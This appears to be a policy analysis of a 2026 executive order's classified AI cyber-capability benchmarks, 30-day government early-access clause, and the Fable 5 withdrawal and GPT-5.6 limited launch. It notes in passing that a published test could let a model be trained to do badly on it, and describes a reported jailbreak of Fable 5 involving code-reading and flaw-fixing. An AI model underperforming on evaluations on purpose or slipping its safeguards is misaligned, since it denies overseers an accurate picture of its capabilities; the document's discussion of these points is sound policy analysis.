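The Federal Register text of section 3 describes a sequence of five steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a set of tests that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. They set a threshold on those tests. A model above it is a covered frontier model.
3. The NSA director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the CISA director and others in the Department of War.
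4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, such as infrastructure operators, who get the model early.

Trump did not specify what the tests should contain. A plausible test would be to give a model 100 programs with known flaws and count how many it can exploit without help. If the threshold were 60, a model that exploited 72 would be covered.

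If the test were published, developers could train a model to do badly on it, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Because the test is secret, a developer may not know where the threshold is until it asks. Section 3(b) therefore lets companies ask about models still "under development", so they can find out before they set a launch date.

The wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA director determines. Read strictly, "such a determination" refers to the threshold. But developers can ask whether a particular model qualifies, so the director presumably decides individual cases too. The director does not have to consult the Treasury Secretary, even though the Secretary shares responsibility for building the process and the Treasury leads the clearinghouse that early access is supposed to help.

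The NSA's role also moves the work away from the Commerce Department. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST, part of that department, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test major models before and after release. The department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used to publish some of its results. Officials told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Gizmodo. Outsiders therefore lost a public source of test results before learning anything about its classified replacement.

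The Congressional Research Service expects that a developer that takes part will work more closely with agencies on security, but will also face more probing questions about its model's design, its training data and the results of its own attempts to make the model misbehave.

### What the 30-day clause covers

Under section 3(b)(ii), the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners". The period therefore ends when those partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner.

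Many summaries shorten this to 30 days before release. In an invented calendar, a company plans to give its new model to a group of banks and utilities on March 31, 2027, and to the public on May 15. The government's access would begin on very different dates depending on how one reads the clause:

| Rule | Government access begins | Time before partners get the model | Time before public release |
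|---|---|---|---|
| The signed order: up to 30 days before release to partners | March 1 | 30 days | 75 days |
| The common summary: 30 days before public release | April 15 | None; partners have had it for 15 days | 30 days |
| The May draft: up to 90 days before release to partners | December 31, 2026 | 90 days | 135 days |

Under the signed text, the NSA could examine the model before any bank or utility received it, whereas the common summary would have partners using the model before the government had seen it.

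Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer a week. The order does not limit the length of the partner stage, which is 45 days in this calendar but could be two days or six months. It also does not require the company to wait for a favorable result. If the NSA were still testing on March 31, nothing in section 3 would stop the company from going ahead.

The clause is hard to apply when a company releases a model to everyone at once, because there is no date on which "other trusted partners" receive it. The sensible reading is then to count back from the public launch. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for a government access period of up to 30 days. A developer that plans a partner stage should count those days back from the start of that stage.

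### How early access could help Gold Eagle

Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. If a bank receives a powerful model before its public release, it can scan its own software, report what it finds and install patches while attackers are still using weaker tools. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had used the same approach since April.

If the partners sent their findings to Gold Eagle, other organizations could benefit too. A small hospital without early access to a model could still install a patch for a flaw that a large bank had used the model to find.

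The link is weaker in the order's text than in this description. Trump gave "the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure" as one purpose of choosing partners, and in section 2(c) he told CISA to help operators get covered models where appropriate, though he did not tell partners to report anything to the clearinghouse. The government could make reporting a condition of early access, but no one has said publicly whether it does.

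The head start also has to be long enough to write patches. Suppose a partner in the invented calendar reports a flaw on April 5. If the software's maker needs 30 days, the patch is ready on May 5, ten days before the public gets the model. If the maker needs 60 days, as an overworked open-source maintainer easily could, the patch arrives on June 4, and for 20 days anyone with the new model could look for the same flaw in unpatched software.

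Officials may have made this problem worse. At a meeting in August, they encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios. That makes sense for testing, because a model's abilities can change late in its development. But if the company in the example waited until April 15 and the government then used its full 30 days, the partners would get the model on the same day as the public.

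### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The department told the company to cut off access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had released to the public. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

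The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a brief by Protect Democracy, an advocacy group suing the government for records. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the action unprecedented.

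The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic received only verbal evidence of the method, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a jailbreak report from Amazon had apparently prompted the action.

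Anthropic spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups. It argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow method would stop all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have known something it did not share. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

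The legal basis was also doubtful. Export controls restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, and showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the rules are a strained fit for this case. One difficulty is that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has said that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release of it, and a model's future answers do not exist yet. Another is that in May 2025 the bureau rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

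The bureau later let an undisclosed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. In a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on July 1.

The withdrawal did not follow the process in section 3. The framework did not exist yet, no official cited a benchmark score, and both models had already been released. The withdrawal also worked against the section's purpose, because the directive took the models away from defenders along with everyone else.

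### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models and said that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would get them at first. It had told the government who those partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

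The OpenAI case looks more like section 3 than the Anthropic case does, because trusted partners used the models before the public did. But section 3(b) describes a developer that already plans to release a model to partners first and offers the government access before then. OpenAI had not planned a partner stage and added one because officials asked.

No published order compels OpenAI to do this, and it may have had good reasons of its own to agree. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says it acted under pressure from the administration. Its main rival's models were still offline, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to take the request seriously.

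### What the companies agreed to

On August 3 a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official's statement covered only the framework in section 3(b), so it does not show that the classified tests in section 3(a) were ready too.

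Officials presented the text to companies at the White House the next day. Forlini (2026) described it as the "current draft", which suggests some details were still open. Fortune (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies present and wrote that those attending had agreed to the arrangement. There is no public list of signatories, and it is unclear whether anyone signed anything. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies were relying largely on memory, Axios reported in September.

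People briefed on the meetings described some of the terms to Axios:

| Subject | The order | The framework, as sources described it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Who reviews them | The NSA director determines what is covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
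| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review before release |
| Security | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Chosen jointly by developer and government | No names known |

The reported definition is broader than the order's in one way, because a "national security risk" could include help with biological weapons, which has nothing to do with hacking. It is narrower in another, because the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, no matter how capable they are at hacking. The framework also reportedly does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". The classified threshold may be more precise, but companies that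 haven't seen it have little information to plan with.

Leaving out open models is a serious gap, because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Chinese companies develop some of the strongest open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said the framework was never the right tool for them. The exemption may not last. Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal that officials at the August meeting told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

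Protect Democracy reads the limits on employees' access as applying to the developer's own staff. If so, a company's engineers might have to stop working with their newest model for as long as a month, which would give the company a good reason to offer less than the full 30 days.

The White House is keeping the voluntary framework secret, which the order does not require. Trump classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked why the White House would not publish it, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor reported that some companies that have not seen the framework may not volunteer because they do not know what they would be volunteering for. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that US allies cannot tell whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.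 That question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before its launch.

On August 7, Protect Democracy requested the framework's text and legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It sued four federal offices on September 1, saying it had received no records, and asked the court to order disclosure by September 30. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the White House had not released the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unpublished on October 13. In early December there was still no public text, list of participants or count of the models reviewed.

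In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement with the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers the companies' internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the six, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, had agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. These commitments are also voluntary, but they are not part of section 3 and do not give the government early access to any model.

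### Whether this is licensing in practice

Developers can decline to take part under section 3, and one that takes part does not need an official's approval to sell its model when the 30 days end. Trump confirmed in section 3(c) that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The administration says the framework is voluntary, and the text supports this. This also explains why the framework leaves open models alone and why companies with less advanced systems can apparently ignore it. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing through this order, because he cited no statute that allows it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

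That reassurance is less useful to a company with 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's models were offline for more than two weeks, and a product launch can suffer lasting damage long before a lawsuit is resolved. The administration's account also does not explain why OpenAI dropped its plan for an open launch before any voluntary framework existed.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, writes of the government's recent moves that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." Some critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order "de facto involuntary licensing" and treated the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases as confirmation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.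 Four days after the Anthropic letter, the Brennan Center (2026) suggested more cautiously that the letter "may" have been a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

On this view, companies cooperate because they have seen what can happen to a competitor. A source familiar with the talks told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A developer planning a billion-dollar launch may much prefer a month's delay to the risk of a sudden withdrawal.

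The Center for American Progress overstates the argument in places. It calls the June action a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c), but the Commerce Department relied on export rules, which that clause does not limit. It also describes the administration as punishing companies for refusing its requests. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, but no public evidence shows that it had refused a request about Fable 5 before the letter arrived. A news report that OpenAI had a "green light" does not show that officials have made approval a formal requirement.

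The critics are therefore right that the government can stop a release and that large developers have reason to act as if they need its consent. But they have not shown that the August framework works as a license, because both of their main examples are from June, before it existed. The best test would be a company declining the review and releasing a covered model anyway, but no such case is public. There is also no known case of officials using the framework to block a release since August.

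A formal license would be easier on companies in some ways, because a licensing law would normally set a standard, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Anthropic got no written explanation, and in September companies in the framework still did not know how to contact the government or who would review their models. Transformer pointed out that the government's hostility to Anthropic also made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive.

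Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Both proposals would give the government more explicit power over new models than section 3 does, but companies could read the rules in advance and enforce them in court.
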